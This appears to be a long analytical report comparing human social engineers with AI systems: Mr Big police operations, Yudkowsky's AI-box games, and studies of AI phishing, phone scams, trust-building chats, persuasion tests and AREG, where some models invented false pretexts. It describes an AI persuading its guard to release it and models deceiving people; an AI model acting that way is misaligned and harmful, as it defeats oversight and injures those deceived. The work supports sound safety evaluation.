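Canadian police have spent months on a single person chosen in advance. In a "Mr Big" operation, undercover officers pose as members of a criminal gang and befriend someone suspected of a serious crime, usually murder. They give the suspect small, well-paid jobs and a social life. Finally the suspect meets the gang's boss, Mr Big, who asks about the crime. Full membership seems to require a confession, and the boss may offer to make the suspect's problem with the police go away.

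The target here is fixed, since a confession from anyone else would be useless. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police in British Columbia reported that Canadian forces had used the technique more than 350 times by 2008. It said they had either charged or cleared the suspect in 75% of cases, and that 95% of prosecutions had ended in a conviction.

These figures don't supply the success rate for a fixed target that the espionage records lack, because a suspect whom the police cleared counts as a success, even though that person may have denied the crime to the end. If every resolved case had led to a prosecution, about 71% of operations (0.75 × 0.95) would have produced a conviction. If the police had cleared half of the suspects in resolved cases and prosecuted the rest, about 36% would have. Some convictions also depended on other evidence. The share of suspects who confessed to Mr Big can't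 be worked out from the published percentages, and the share of innocent suspects who did is even harder to estimate.

Nelson Hart's case shows how much effort police could put into winning over one person. His three-year-old twin daughters drowned in a lake in Newfoundland in 2002, and the police suspected him but had too little evidence to charge him. When the undercover operation began more than two years later, he was unemployed and living on welfare, and he rarely left home without his wife. Over four months, officers staged 63 scenarios with him. They paid him more than $15,000, took him to hotels and expensive restaurants across Canada, and became his best friends. The operation cost over $400,000.

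At the meeting with Mr Big, Hart first said that he had had a seizure and that the deaths were an accident. Mr Big told him not to lie. Hart then said he had killed the girls, and two days later he showed an officer how he had done it. A jury convicted him of murder.

In *R v Hart* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the jury should not have heard the confessions. Hart had strong reasons to tell the boss what he wanted to hear, his accounts of the drowning contradicted each other, and no other evidence confirmed them. The Court held that confessions from Mr Big operations are inadmissible unless the prosecution shows that their value as evidence outweighs the harm they do to a fair trial. Judges must consider the inducements, any threats, the length of the operation and the suspect's personality, and look for signs that the confession is true. Prosecutors soon dropped the case,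 and Hart went free.

Two months later, in *R v Mack* (2014), the same Court upheld a murder conviction after a similar operation. Dax Mack had told undercover officers that he had shot his roommate and burned the body, and he led them to a fire pit that held the remains. He had less to gain from joining the gang than Hart did, and only the killer was likely to know what was in the pit.

Mr Big operations can produce false confessions. A Manitoba court convicted Kyle Unger of murder in 1992, partly because he had confessed in such an operation and partly because of a hair from the crime scene. DNA tests later showed that the hair wasn't his, and he was acquitted in 2009. A false confession is a disaster for the police, but it still counts as successful influence. It is arguably a more impressive success than a true confession, because an innocent man has to say something false that could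 put him in prison for life, while a guilty man only has to tell his closest friends a secret.

Neither man knew that. Hart thought he was talking to a criminal who valued honesty and could offer him a future. Doing what was asked had grave consequences, but refusing would have seemed riskier to him. So even a confession rate of 70% wouldn't mean that a skilled team could get 70% of people to do something they knew would ruin them.

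### The AI-box games

The last piece of evidence is much smaller and comes from a game. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that locking a highly intelligent AI in a computer and letting it communicate only by text would not be safe, because the AI would talk its guard into releasing it. Some people replied that nothing an AI could say would make them let it out, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

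Under his rules, one person plays the AI and the other the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily agrees to let the AI out. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep reading and replying but doesn't have to be reasonable, and may answer every argument with simply "no". Both agree not to publish the conversation.

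Yudkowsky won the first two games, in 2002, with little money at stake. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. As he recounts in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky won three of five games, a success rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. He won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes games, which is weak evidence that higher stakes helped the gatekeepers. If stakes made no difference, three wins distributed at random among the five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

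Another player, who writes as Tuxedage, reported on the forum LessWrong that he lost a game in January 2013 and won two later that year. Nobody keeps a complete list, and a win makes a better story than a loss, so totals from online reports probably overstate how often the AI player wins.

The wins are difficult to interpret because the transcripts are secret and outsiders have to take the players' word for what happened. The AI player may have found an argument or a form of emotional pressure that would work on a real guard. Or the gatekeeper may have decided that a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously, which would be a reason to give in to a person playing an AI but not to an actual AI. The rules forbid the AI player to raise such real-world considerations, but they can't stop the gatekeeper from thinking of them. Secrecy does allow the AI player to use personal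 material that the gatekeeper would never want published.

The gatekeepers weren't a random sample either. They had heard of the game, found it interesting and volunteered for two hours of attempted manipulation. Such people may enjoy ideas enough to follow an argument when others would simply refuse. But unlike most targets of fraud or espionage, they knew exactly what the operator wanted and had announced that they would not give in. The wins show that a warning and a firm intention don't always protect someone, but not how often the same people would have given in if they had risked losing their job or their freedom.

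### Comparing the campaigns

The table compares the three kinds of campaign. For Mr Big operations, it uses Hart's case where no general figure exists.

| | Spy recruitment | Mr Big operations | AI-box games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Officer picks among people with the right access | Police need one particular suspect | Gatekeeper volunteers |
| Time | Months or years | Four months | Two hours or more |
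| Resources | Money, files and the backing of a state | A team of actors and over $400,000 | Typed messages |
| Cost of complying | Prison or death, usually known to the target | Life in prison, hidden from the target | A lost game, sometimes with a lost bet |
| Published results | Some successes, no failures | 75% of suspects charged or cleared | Three wins in five for Yudkowsky |

The AI-box games come closest to isolating skill with words, because the operator can use only words. In a Mr Big operation, the police replace much of the suspect's social life, so it makes little sense to credit the result to the eloquence of the officer who plays the boss. Hart might have resisted the same officer if they had met as strangers and talked for two hours, and he did resist the earlier, ordinary police interviews.

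The more risk a target can see in complying, the worse our data on success rates. We have a success rate for the games, where the target risks only money, and a rough one for the Mr Big operations, where the target doesn't see the danger. We have none for the recruitment of spies, who usually do understand what they are risking. An intelligence service could in principle calculate one from its own files by counting everyone its officers tried to cultivate as recruits. It would still have to work out which of the people who agreed had meant it, as the CIA found in Cuba.

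## AI systems tested against human operators

To compare AI systems with human operators, researchers have to give both similar targets and count how many refuse each, because even a complete record of a spy service's successes and failures wouldn't show how an AI system would have done with the same people. Several teams have run such comparisons since 2023, using phishing emails, phone calls, a week of friendly messages, and political arguments. The AI systems usually matched or beat the humans, though in one large phishing experiment a human did more than twice as well as the AI.

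In a fair comparison, the AI and the human operator have the same information about the target and make the same request. The human operators must also be skilled, because outperforming unskilled ones doesn't show how the AI compares with professionals. The experiments vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

### Phishing emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 people from universities into four groups, emailed them, and counted how many clicked on a link. The participants had signed up for what they thought were targeted marketing emails.

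| Who wrote the email | Clicked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers (an edited spam email) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The targets were fixed, although nobody had picked them for what they knew or controlled. The AI system used GPT-4o to research each person online, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them an individual email. It found accurate and useful information on 88% of them.

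The human experts sent their whole group the same email, which offered research posts to students of any discipline. So the experiment compares tailored emails from an AI with one well-chosen general email from humans. About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal content made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group, but the tailoring didn't produce more clicks. Doing the AI's research and writing by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes for each recipient, and nobody knows how many clicks experts would have got with that much effort.

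The groups are also too small to show that the AI and the experts were equally good. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI being about 26 percentage points worse to about 26 points better. The researchers chose the sample size to detect large effects, such as the gap between the spam email and the other emails.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports that a formatting error changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked (the paper gives 72%), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. But if the error made the email more convincing, the experts' real click rate was closer to 38%, and the AI's was about 15 points higher.

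Only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their $5 gift card within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others rarely check their email, so the rates among people who saw the message would be higher. But an attacker with a fixed target has to count an unread email as a failure.

A year before the tie, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that human-written emails reached click rates of up to 79%, compared with up to 44% for GPT-4's. Between the two experiments, the AI's best rate rose by about 10 points, while the human rate fell by 25. Most of the gap therefore closed because the human emails did worse, so the tie is weaker evidence of rapid AI progress than it appears. The human rate may have fallen only because the emails and recipients were different.

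### When the human tailors each email too

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) compared a human expert with language models in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, giving both much the same material. They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which was running phishing training for its 7,741 employees and had told them so a week before the first email. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 employees chosen at random from those with public information online, spending five minutes reading web pages and two minutes writing for each one. Language models wrote to 3,310 others, using the same kind of pages and the same set of invented senders.

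Of the 99 people who received the researcher's emails, 24 (24%) clicked, compared with 330 of the 3,177 people (10%) who received the AI's. Everyone else received general emails, and about 4% of them clicked, whether a human or an AI had written the email. The human's lead over the AI (95% interval roughly 6 to 23 points) is too large to be explained by chance in who received which email. But one person wrote all the human emails, and a second expert might have done much better or much worse.

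The AI was also weak. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own hardware, the largest with 14 billion parameters, to model an attacker who avoids online services and to protect employees' data. The models' loss to a human who tailored every email doesn't contradict the tie in the earlier experiment, where a much stronger model competed with humans who tailored none. Neither experiment tested a leading model against an expert who wrote to each person individually.

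A more advanced model could outperform one researcher who had seven minutes per email, so Czybik and colleagues are wrong to treat the researcher's 24% as an upper bound for such models.

Fixed targets are often prominent, and the AI's tailored emails worked less well on people with a large online presence. They got clicks from about 12% of employees with little or moderate public information but only 6% of those with the most. General emails got clicks from between 5% and 6% of this last group, so tailoring made almost no difference. The researchers found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and included fewer personal details in the email. A better model might not have this problem. People with long public profiles may also be warier, although they weren't significantly less likely to click on the general emails.

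Other comparisons used different kinds of human writer. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with about 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as emails by communications professionals. These professionals write clearly for a living but don't normally deceive people. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), Francia, Taylor and colleagues asked willing targets to rank text messages that GPT-4 and humans had personalised for them. Rankings measure how convincing the messages seem, not whether people would act on them.

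### Phone calls

Unlike a single email, a phone call tests whether an operator can respond to doubts as they arise. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, a calling system that combines GPT-4 Turbo with commercial speech software. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two calls were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number (all fictional).

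The researchers divided 240 participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. Across all four groups, 124 participants (52%) disclosed what the caller wanted.

| What participants knew | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| Only that they should act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| That secretaries shouldn't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
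| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| That phone attackers had already deceived the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

ViKing's success rate also varied with the information it requested. It got the chief executive's number in 61% of attempts, the social security number in 50% and the password in 44%.

No humans made the same calls, so these figures can't show whether Viking was better or worse than a person. Its 77% can't fairly be compared with the 40% of unwarned staff in Twente who installed software for student callers. The Twente staff were protecting their own computers, whereas ViKing's targets were paid to play secretaries with made-up secrets and may have thought that a good secretary helps callers.

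ViKing may also have given up too early, because it was instructed not to insist too much. Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or suggesting an email. A practised human caller might have known how to respond to these deflections.

A human team and an AI competed in August 2024, in a special match at the DEF CON phone contest. Carpenter (2024), who built the AI callers and works for the training company KnowBe4, describes the match in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*. Each side had 22 minutes. The AI obtained 17 items of information and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450. Their better pretext got them several of the most valuable items at the start of the call.

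Carpenter concludes that the AI can "definitely" perform at the level of an experienced social engineer, but one match is weak evidence for that. If both sides had collected items at the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12 would happen almost half the time. Carpenter describes the opponents only as "the human team", so they may not have been experienced, and even volunteers from the audience scored close to the average in the 2015 contest. He also doesn't say how many employees refused.

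He also argues that the humans' advantage hardly counts, because anyone could write a better pretext into the AI's instructions. That is true, but the winning idea would then have come from a person. Carpenter had already written about 1,500 words of instructions for each AI caller. The match compared a human team with a human using AI callers, and humans did the planning on both sides.

The organisers held a contest for AI callers alone in 2025. *Hacking the Human Voice*, an account by the winning security company, DirectDefense, describes five teams whose systems phoned employees of assigned companies. DirectDefense used GPT-4o and a commercial calling service, and its AI persuaded one employee to open a web address and read out an error code. The judges also gave credit for technical innovation and creativity, so even the ranking of the AI callers didn't depend only on what they got people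 to do.

Some researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people and AI voices read identical scam scripts, and listeners judged which voices were human. Those judgments don't measure whether listeners would have done as the caller asked, since someone can be sure that a caller is human and still hang up.

### A week of friendly messages

Many frauds depend on weeks of trust-building that a single call can't reproduce. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed workers from the scam compounds, also ran a seven-day experiment on this stage of romance-baiting. Of the 32 volunteers they enrolled, mostly from a university community, 22 finished. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One was an AI agent that mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a plan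 based on scammers' playbooks, but without any romance.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%, which corresponds to ten and four people out of 22. The 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the humans.

The overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because the same people answered both requests. A paired test depends on how many of them complied with both, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a gap this large would arise by chance 3% of the time. The figure would be 7% if one of the four refused the AI and 18% if all four did. The result favours the AI but could be due to chance. The evidence that volunteers trusted the AI more is stronger (p =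 0.007 for the overall trust score).

The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, with a different reason for each. Someone who dislikes puzzles might turn down the request even from a person they trusted completely. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half of the volunteers.

The human partners were people from the first author's university who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, though press reports called them experts. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and would probably do better. The partners resemble the compounds' new recruits more than the specialists who handle the final stage.

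The AI may have succeeded largely because it was attentive. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". It wrote short messages with pauses and occasional typing errors, and it restarted the conversation after long silences. An AI in a real fraud would have the same advantages over a worker managing dozens of chats. But the volunteers had agreed to talk for 15 minutes every day, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI could have kept a stranger interested.

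When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It also suggests that there were signs people could notice if they had a reason to look, as a target who had heard about AI scammers would.

### Debaters, canvassers and donations

The best human comparators took part in a 2026 study of expert persuaders, which involved no deception about money or secrets. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much newer than the models in the phishing and phone studies. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a human or an AI, without being told which.

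| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have said in their own conversations. The coaching raised their persuasive effect by one point, which is within the margin of error.

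The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but did no better than the tournament's best amateurs. Their experience may not transfer well to typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans might be more persuasive by voice or face to face, and that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the groups they tested.

These results are averages over willing participants, so they provide little information about any one target. The participants closest to hard targets were those who initially opposed the proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on which group of humans they talked to.

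In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

That is more than three times the effect, but much of it came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more. The 6-point difference is more relevant here because an operator who wants a password has to persuade someone who would otherwise refuse. Even those people, though, were only giving away money they had just been given.

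In September 2026 the researchers recontacted all participants. Among those who answered the opinion questions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Such fading would be a serious problem for a case officer who needs an agent to keep spying for years, but not for a caller who needs one password today.

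### Why the AI won the arguments

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. An average debater's reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and started in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the AI's replies to about human length and speed. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.6.

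The limits also cut the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much opinions moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

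A slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after eight hours of coaching. But the extra advantage it has at full speed would be hard to use in many kinds of targeted influence. On the phone, an AI can't talk much faster than a person without sounding strange. A supposed new friend who answers every text within a second with 300 words would soon arouse suspicion. A help-desk worker deciding whether to reset a password doesn't need dozens of facts.

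Volume also can't explain the result of the week-long trust experiment, because the AI's designers told it to write only 10 to 30 words at a time and built in delays. If it really was better than its human rivals, it was for other reasons, such as being constantly available and showing interest in the other person. An evaluation that measures how well a model argues could miss these completely.

### How much individual talent matters

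If persuaders differ widely in ability, a human baseline depends heavily on whether the people tested are typical or exceptional. In these political conversations, they differed surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between individuals in the same group. If their abilities follow a bell curve, 95% of a group's members are within about 1.4 points of its average.

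None of the 318 individual estimates exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The highest, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points. The statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, and the crowd workers held only about eight conversations each, so the model might obscure a few unusually talented persuaders. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were nominally significantly above the AI's average, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

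The wide spread of scores in the DEF CON contests and the reputation of the CIA's natural recruiters give some reason to think that social engineers differ more than this, though luck and easy targets could explain both. Talent may matter less in arguing for a policy from prepared facts than in deciding whom to approach, when to ask and what to say when the target becomes suspicious. If social engineers did differ this little, it would hardly matter which ones a tester hired for a baseline.

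### Who the humans were

The table sets out whom each AI system competed against.

| Comparison | Human operators | AI system | Could operators choose their targets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Experts who sent everyone the same email | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 54% each |
| Czybik and colleagues | One researcher, seven minutes per email | Small local models | No | Human 24%, AI 10% |
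| Carpenter | A contest team | AI callers with human-written instructions | Several people called | AI got more items, humans more points |
| Gressel and colleagues | University staff with six hours' training | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | No | AI 46%, humans 18% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Elite debaters | Several leading models | No | AI ahead by 4.6 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Professional canvassers | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | AI ahead by 14.7 pence |

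The most accomplished human operators were the debaters and canvassers, who worked honestly. Those who practised deception were mostly researchers, contest entrants or beginners. None of the experiments included a working fraudster or a case officer.

Weak human comparators make an AI look better than it is. Testing old models understates what current AI can do, and every test of deception in the table used models from 2025 or earlier. We can't assume that the two errors cancel out. The AI that lost most clearly was also the weakest, so its defeat would give a developer very weak evidence about a leading model.

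## Skills that AI persuasion evaluations do not measure

Some developers test a model's persuasiveness before releasing it, and the results can affect the release. These tests mostly measure how far the model shifts a stranger's opinion in one conversation. Con artists and case officers do much of their work outside such conversations. They choose whom to approach, find a way to make contact, and later return to the same person with further requests. Few AI evaluations cover these skills.

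### What developers and regulators test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level of manipulative ability at which the company would need a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable) before releasing a model. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and expects it may change a lot.

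This definition fits mass manipulation better than targeted influence. A model that talked one in 50 help-desk workers into resetting a password would hardly be changing beliefs systematically, but one such success can expose the data of millions of customers, as the Odido call showed. The framework treats cyber attacks separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four key skills for its cyber tests: reconnaissance, building tools, using them and staying hidden. Deceiving an employee isn't one of them, so both sets of tests could miss a help-desk call.

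Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online to test Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation. Some chatted with a model that had instructions to win them over to a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with arguments for or against the position. The researchers measured everyone's opinion before and after, and asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. The model beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, and Google DeepMind concluded that it was well short of the level that would require a safety case.

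Comparing a chatbot with flashcards shows how much more persuasive it is than static text, but not whether it persuades people better or worse than a competent salesperson would, let alone a con artist.

The finding of no significant improvement is also weak. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that the odds of reversing someone's opinion more than doubled on average between the two models, but the error bars were too wide for the difference to be significant. They think the newer model is most likely more persuasive. That is a lot to conclude from such noisy data, but they are right that the test was too small to rule out a large improvement.

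Akbulut and colleagues later extended the method to nine studies on persuasion about public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model the same hidden goal in two versions. In the first they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and in the second they told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique in the first version and 8.8% in the second. The extra manipulation mostly made no significant difference to what people believed or did, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion, perhaps because the model used them more on people who were resisting.

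Google DeepMind still lists manipulation as a risk, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses it at length, including through tests by outsiders. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyber attacks.

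In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It had already built several persuasion tests, which Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) describe in *It's the Thought that Counts*. In two of them, a model tries to get another model to donate money or to say a particular word. In a third, people judge how persuasive written arguments are, as they did in a study that Anthropic published in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 experiments with political chatbots measured only opinions.

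The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Researchers can't cause such harm on purpose, so any test before release has to be a proxy evaluation, which tests a safer task in place of the dangerous one.

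### Whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. The model is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and a third reads the conversation and judges whether the first tried. The 600 statements fall into six categories, ranging from harmless facts to incitement of serious crimes.

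The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind, so it matters less that a language model is an unrealistic substitute for a human victim. Using a simulated user also lets the researchers include topics that no ethics board would let them try on people. When Kowal and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of the most harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, although its rate fell from about 90% to 25% when it had more time to reason.

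These results are useful for assessing safeguards, but they don't measure ability. A model may readily argue a case but do it badly. Another may refuse every time only because it was trained to, so a score near zero can't support an argument that a model is unable to persuade people.

The statements also differ from a social engineer's requests in being openly harmful, which gives the model an obvious reason to refuse. A request like "Please log in to the new portal before noon" looks ordinary, and whether it does harm depends on who sends it, so a model that refuses to defend terrorism might still write that email.

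### Taking money from another model

The Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, or *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), measures persuasion by how much money the target hands over. One model played a fundraiser or salesperson, and another played a savvy consumer who had just won $100 in a lottery. Each could send up to ten messages. A third model counted the money the consumer handed over, ignoring promises and conditional offers. Eight models played each other in both roles, in 280 games. The consumer lost about $20 on average and kept everything in 29% of games.

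This design has some advantages over an opinion survey. The persuader has to ask for something and deal with objections, and can ask again. Some persuaders also made up names, organisations and stories of hardship that weren't in their instructions, so the game offers a little evidence about how models invent a pretext.

One of its main findings, that asking for money gradually works much better, is less informative than it seems. Sakhawat and Sadab report that persuaders who got three or more separate payments took 61.4% of the money, compared with 22.2% for those who got it in a single payment. But they classify a strategy as gradual only if the consumer paid at least three times, which leaves out persuaders who tried a gradual approach and failed. The average payment in the tournament was about $20, so three payments would come to about $60 even if asking gradually were no more persuasive.

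The game's results may depend more on the target than on the persuader. The average loss ranged from 4% to 37% of the money depending on which model played the consumer, but only from 11% to 28% depending on which played the persuader. A developer could make a model look harmless by testing it against GPT-5.2, or dangerous by testing it against Mixtral, an older model that lost the most. Nobody knows which of the eight models, if any, is most like a person.

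The timing also differs from that of human fraud. The first three turns accounted for 57.5% of payments, and later turns favoured the consumer. In romance-baiting, the large payments come after weeks of conversation. The difference may be because a model playing a consumer doesn't get lonely or grow fond of anyone, or because ten messages are too few.

### Ten skills and the closest tests

The table lists ten skills that seem to matter in the human records. The last column gives the closest test of each skill from among the developers' evaluations, the two designs above, and the experiments that compared AI with people or had AI make deceptive calls.

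| Skill | Human record | Closest AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Scam compounds drop unpromising people, and case officers look for access and a motive | None |
| Researching the target | The best DEF CON callers had researched the company thoroughly | Phishing experiments in which AI looked people up online |
| Getting a first reply | In the Chicago fake scam, 68.5% of people never engaged | Phishing experiments that counted clicks |
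| Inventing and keeping a pretext | Click rates at UCSD Health varied 17-fold with the pretext | AREG, in part |
| Using voice or several channels | IBM's click rate tripled when its testers also phoned | Phone calls, but not calls combined with messages |
| Building a relationship over weeks | Romance-baiting, spy recruitment and "Mr Big" operations | One week of messages with 22 people |
| Raising requests by degrees | Call-centre victims went from about $250 to an average of $9,100 | AREG, between models |
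| Recovering from suspicion | The weakest DEF CON callers gave up at the slightest resistance | Phone calls and AREG, in part |
| Keeping the target from consulting others | When an organisation tried to stop a scam, about half of the targets lost nothing | None |
| Obtaining a costly act | Fraud victims lose their savings and spies risk prison | None |

The human evidence is better for some rows than others, and it rarely shows how much better experts are than beginners. A developer would still want to know whether a model can complete each stage.

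### Finding someone and getting a reply

In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, each person who talked to the model had to complete at least five exchanges. The model didn't need to find these people or get them to reply. An operator who contacts strangers has to do both. If 5% of strangers reply and a model persuades 40% of those who do, it succeeds with 2% of the people it contacts. Doubling the reply rate would raise that figure as much as doubling the persuasion rate, but a persuasion test would detect only the second change.

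Choosing targets can matter even more. In the earlier example of a company with 200 employees, recognising the 20 who might comply raised the success rate from 3% to 30%. An evaluator could test this skill without deceiving anyone again by using a company that has already run a phishing test and whose employees agree to take part. The evaluator would give a model the employees' public profiles, ask it to pick out those who clicked, and compare its choices with random ones. This would also show whether public information helps identify likely targets, which it may not.

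The phishing experiments cover research and first contact, and they produced real clicks from people who weren't expecting that particular email. But the model didn't choose the recipients. The experiments also ended at the click, so they can't show whether the model could have continued the conversation and talked a doubtful recipient into the next step.

### Keeping up a story

A pretext has to hold up under questioning and sometimes under an independent check. The consumer in AREG could ask a fundraiser for proof but couldn't call the charity to verify the claim. Asking for proof correlated with keeping the money (0.38) more strongly than anything else the consumer did. The persuaders may have been bad at dealing with suspicion, or the models that asked for proof may have been cautious anyway and would have kept their money against a much better persuader.

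In some tests, such as the 2024 phone match, a person supplied the AI's pretext, so the tests measured how well the AI delivered a story but not whether it could invent one. An evaluation could test that skill by giving the model only a company's name and a goal. The skill matters for estimating risk because a beginner who wants help with fraud is unlikely to have a good pretext ready.

Text-only tests, including all nine of Google DeepMind's studies, can't show how a model handles an interruption, a long silence or a worried tone of voice. Akbulut and colleagues name audio and video as subjects for future work, along with companionship and romance. The phone experiments fill part of this gap, but they don't cover campaigns in which an email prepares the target for a call and a text message follows up. In such a campaign, the model would have to keep its story consistent across all three.

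Staying consistent gets harder over weeks of contact, because an operator has to remember what the target said about a sister's illness ten days ago and what the operator said in reply. The closest test lasted one week, while the police spent four months on Nelson Hart. Researchers could use simulated targets to test whether a model contradicts itself over four months, but simulation can't show whether a person would grow attached to it.

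### Getting the act

Participants in the policy studies couldn't leave their browser window, because the researchers had invented the non-profit organisations and didn't want anyone to look them up. This was reasonable for the experiment, but it meant the model didn't have to stop people from checking its story, which is part of a con artist's work. The restriction probably makes the model look more effective than it would be outside the experiment.

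Akbulut and colleagues also made the requests themselves instead of having the model make them. After the conversation, they offered each participant a small commitment, such as signing a petition, and then a larger one that involved money. The design therefore shows whether a conversation leaves people more willing to act, but not whether the model can time a request well or choose its size.

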